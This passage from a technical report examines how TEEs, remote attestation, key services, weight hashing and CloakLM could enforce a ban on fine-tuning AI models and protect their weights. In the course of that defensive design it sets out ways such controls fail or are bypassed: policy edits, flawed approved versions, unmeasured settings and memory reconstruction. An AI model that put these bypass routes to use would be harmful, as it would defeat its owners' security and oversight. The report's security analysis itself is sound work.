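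The ban therefore fails if an attacker can change the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a cloud provider's key service is convenient, but an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account could get the weights with a simple policy edit. Owners can avoid this by running their own key service, but they then have to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. A key service inside the TEE is even harder to build, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as requiring it.

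They also suggest logging every use of the key and keeping the service offline except when a server needs the weights. This would be little trouble for a research cluster that loads a model once and keeps it loaded for weeks.

If an old approved version of the program has a flaw that lets users run their own code, an intruder could start that version, pass attestation and get the key. The owner has to remove that version's hash from the list as soon as anyone finds the flaw. The key service must also refuse approved programs that are running in debug mode, because an outsider could watch what they do.

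Reviewers read source code, but the hardware measures the compiled program, and whoever compiles it could add code the reviewers never saw. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. Each party can then build its own copy and compare the hashes.

Small programs are much easier to review. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a service that forwards requests to AI models and has only 851 lines of code in its trusted path. They planted ten violations of its security rules and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. This result is encouraging, but a program that runs a large model depends on far more code.

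Anthropic describes a way to keep the trusted part of the system small. A loader runs in its own virtual machine and looks like an accelerator to the rest of the system. It accepts only programs signed by a build server. The server ensures that several engineers have reviewed each program. An operator could then limit its search for training paths to the loader and those programs.

Some owners won't want to publish their source code. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposed running automated audits inside a TEE, which signs the verdict together with a hash of the source code. Another certificate links that source code to the finished program, so an outsider can confirm that the program passed without reading its source code. The prototype used Bandit, a security analyser, on Python code. Someone would still have to write an audit that looks for training paths.

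### Keys tied to a program in SeSeMI

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already built an inference system, *SeSeMI*, that releases keys this way. It uses SGX, Intel's technology for isolating single programs, to protect models and users' data on rented cloud servers. Its key service keeps a list of permitted combinations of model, program and user, and releases the keys only if both the model's owner and the user have approved the combination.

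SeSeMI identifies the program by hashing the code that loads and runs the model, but not the weights. An owner can therefore replace the model without another program review, but the hash doesn't show which weights the program loaded.

An operator could use the same kind of list to make exceptions to a fine-tuning ban. One entry could let a student open a model with the inference program, and another could let an approved auditor open the same model with a training program. The student couldn't open the model with the training program, because the list would have no entry for that combination.

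The system relies on the enclave's code having no vulnerabilities, which Hu, Wu and colleagues assume. They suggest that static analysis, which examines code without running it, could establish this because the code only loads a model and runs it. They added 780 lines to existing inference frameworks and allowed only three calls into the TEE and two out of it, apart from those in Intel's own libraries. Static analysis could also help show that a program has no training path, especially if its framework has no code for computing gradients. But they tested small image classifiers on ordinary processors, and the software that runs a large language model on GPUs would be much harder to analyse.

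### What a hash of the weights proves

Attestation normally describes a machine as it starts, before it has loaded any weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models in TEEs, extends attestation to the weights with a tree of hashes. It splits the weights into blocks of 4,096 bytes, or about 34 million blocks for a 140 GB model. It hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until one 32-byte hash remains. That hash goes into the kernel's start-up settings, which attestation covers. The kernel checks each block as the server reads it and returns an error if any bit is wrong.

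The hashes are about 0.8 percent of the size of the weights. In Tinfoil's own tests, loading a model from a fast drive took about 80 percent longer, but inference ran at full speed because the checks stop once the weights are in GPU memory. Users can therefore confirm which weights the server loaded, but not that those weights stayed the same afterwards.

To find out, an operator could also hash the weights in GPU memory before and after each job. If the hashes match, the loaded weights were the same at both times. The table shows how much could still have happened in between:

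| What happened during the job | Hashes before and after | What could prevent or reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A program updated the loaded weights | Differ | The hashes reveal it |
| A program updated the weights, then restored them | Match | Memory that the program can't write to |
| A user trained an adapter | Match | Reviewing the program for a training path |
| A program copied the weights and trained the copy | Match | Reviewing the program; limiting its memory |
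| Someone trained a stolen copy on other machines | Match | Egress caps, before the theft |

The code that computes the hashes has to be outside the user's control, because a job that controls it could report the old hash again.

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a program while it runs, by compiling it so that almost every write to memory goes through a monitor. If code outside the requested operation tries to write to its output, the monitor records a violation in the signed report. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks.

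A monitor like this could detect an update to the weights even if someone reversed it later. But the prototype monitors code on the main processor, while a large model's weights are in GPU memory, where GPU programs can change them directly.

### Approved programs that run other people's code

Attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues put it. This is a serious problem for research clusters, where people want to run their own code. A Python interpreter with PyTorch installed has the same hash whether a researcher's script plots activations or trains an adapter. If the key service has approved that interpreter, it will receive genuine signatures and release the weights in both cases.

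The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that confidential virtual machines are meant to work like any other virtual machine, so developers no longer need to write special software for a trusted execution environment (TEE). This makes it easy for an operator to put an entire Python environment in one and get a valid attestation report that shows almost nothing about what users can do.

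| | Fixed inference program | Restricted graph executor | General Python environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users supply | Prompts and settings | A graph of permitted operations | Any script |
| What attestation identifies | Everything that can run | The executor and its allowlist | The interpreter and its libraries |
| Whether users can train | No, if the review was right | Sometimes, by combining permitted operations | Yes |
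| What needs review | Each release of the program | Each release, and how operations can combine | Every script |
| Interpretability research | Only what the program includes | Many kinds of experiment | Almost any kind |

A fixed program is the easiest to check, but it may still contain training code. NVIDIA's FLARE software supports federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. NVIDIA's design requires prior review of all code, bans user-supplied code while the system runs, and starts jobs only from predefined configurations. Many of these jobs still train models.

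In NVIDIA's design, the host can edit a folder of settings that may change how the program behaves, and the start-up measurements don't cover that folder. If one of those settings turned training on or off, the program's hash would be the same either way. The operator should include the settings in the measurements or, better, leave the training code out of the program.

A restricted graph executor would accept experiments like NNsight's early intervention graphs and refuse any operation that isn't on its allowlist. If the allowlist is part of the program, attestation covers it too. This would help outsiders check what a service like NDIF is running, since its public code doesn't show the live version or settings. But attestation wouldn't stop users from training adapters on their own machines with gradients from the server, as they can on NDIF, because the executor would still be running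 every step correctly.

For general Python code, an operator can attest the environment the code runs in instead of the code itself. Edgeless Systems does this in version 1.0 of Continuum, its confidential inference product, because the inference code changes too often to review each time. The code runs in a sandbox where it can communicate only with the GPU and a proxy that encrypts the data. This prevents the code from leaking users' prompts, but it would not prevent fine-tuning, because a training script needs little more than a GPU and could run in the same sandbox.

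A Python environment could also record each script before running it by adding the script's hash to the attestation report, which has room for data from the running software. An auditor could later match those hashes to stored copies of the scripts and read them. This would give the auditor good evidence of training, but only after it had happened. If the environment instead ran only scripts that reviewers had approved, it would prevent training but bring back the delays of reviewing research code.

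### Limits of the accelerator hardware

Large models run mainly on accelerators, so the protection has to cover them. In the simplest design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the accelerator has its own TEE and decrypts the weights itself, while the host only passes on encrypted data. In another design, the main processor and the accelerator each have a TEE. The processor's TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them and sends them to the accelerator. A flaw in the processor's TEE could expose the weights even if the accelerator had no flaws.

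Attestation also depends on the processor. NVIDIA's FLARE design checks the processor while the machine starts and the GPU afterwards, so the proof about the GPU relies on the proof about the processor. If an accelerator has no TEE, an operator can connect it to the processor's TEE, but data then travels between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach isn't completely secure.

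*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that the weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory even with NVIDIA's confidential computing turned on. The hardware controls which software can read that memory, but someone who could probe the chip directly might recover the weights. The protection also doesn't cover the ordinary network between racks. If a model runs across several machines, one machine without confidential computing breaks the guarantee for all of them.

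The designs of Xie, Chantasantitam, and Hu, Wu and their colleagues all leave physical attacks out of scope. Whether this matters depends on who might break the ban. A student who connects remotely can't open the server, but a university that hosts a laboratory's secret weights can, so the laboratory still has to trust the people who control the building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's two highest security levels call for TEEs with protection against physical attacks.

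### Speed and current services

Confidential computing may slow inference, but estimates differ. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, ran a chat system on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode and found the added delay negligible for models of about 32 billion parameters. Jain and colleagues, citing other studies, give an overhead of about 10 to 20 percent. Either slowdown would probably be acceptable on most research clusters.

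Companies already sell services that provide much of what a ban would need. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes one that runs models inside confidential virtual machines. Its attestation covers the firmware, kernel, inference program, container policy, and the GPU's firmware and driver. Customers' data is sent only after the attestation has been verified. Google Cloud offers a preview of confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for fine-tuning as well as inference, so a cluster that advertises confidential computing may still allow training.

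An outside auditor could test a ban by making a harmless change to the approved program, starting the changed version, and confirming that the key service withholds the key. As with signed programs, the auditor would also need to read the source code of everything on the approved list.

### CloakLM for machines without confidential computing

CloakLM, described by Jain and colleagues, is a software defence that works on ordinary GPUs and makes stolen memory harder to use. Software normally stores a model's weights in long continuous blocks of GPU memory, so a thief who copies the raw contents can work out which numbers belong to which layer. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters the weights across memory, and slows copying by filling the link between processor and GPU with dummy traffic.

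Jain and colleagues could reconstruct up to 11 GB of a model from copied GPU memory in about eight hours without CloakLM, but with it, the same method could not reconstruct even 64 MB in that time. The method tries different arrangements of the memory until the model gives a known correct answer, and they acknowledge that attackers may find better methods.

CloakLM caused no measurable delay during inference. Loading took an extra 9.1 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. The paper reports this as about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, though the times fit 1.1 seconds per billion parameters better. Rearranging the memory again takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and an operator can do this once or repeat it occasionally.

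Unlike a TEE, CloakLM can't prove which program is running, and it assumes that the machine serving the model is trustworthy. CloakLM could make it harder for a thief to steal the weights and fine-tune them elsewhere. But a user's script on the serving machine reads the weights in their normal order, so it can still fine-tune them.
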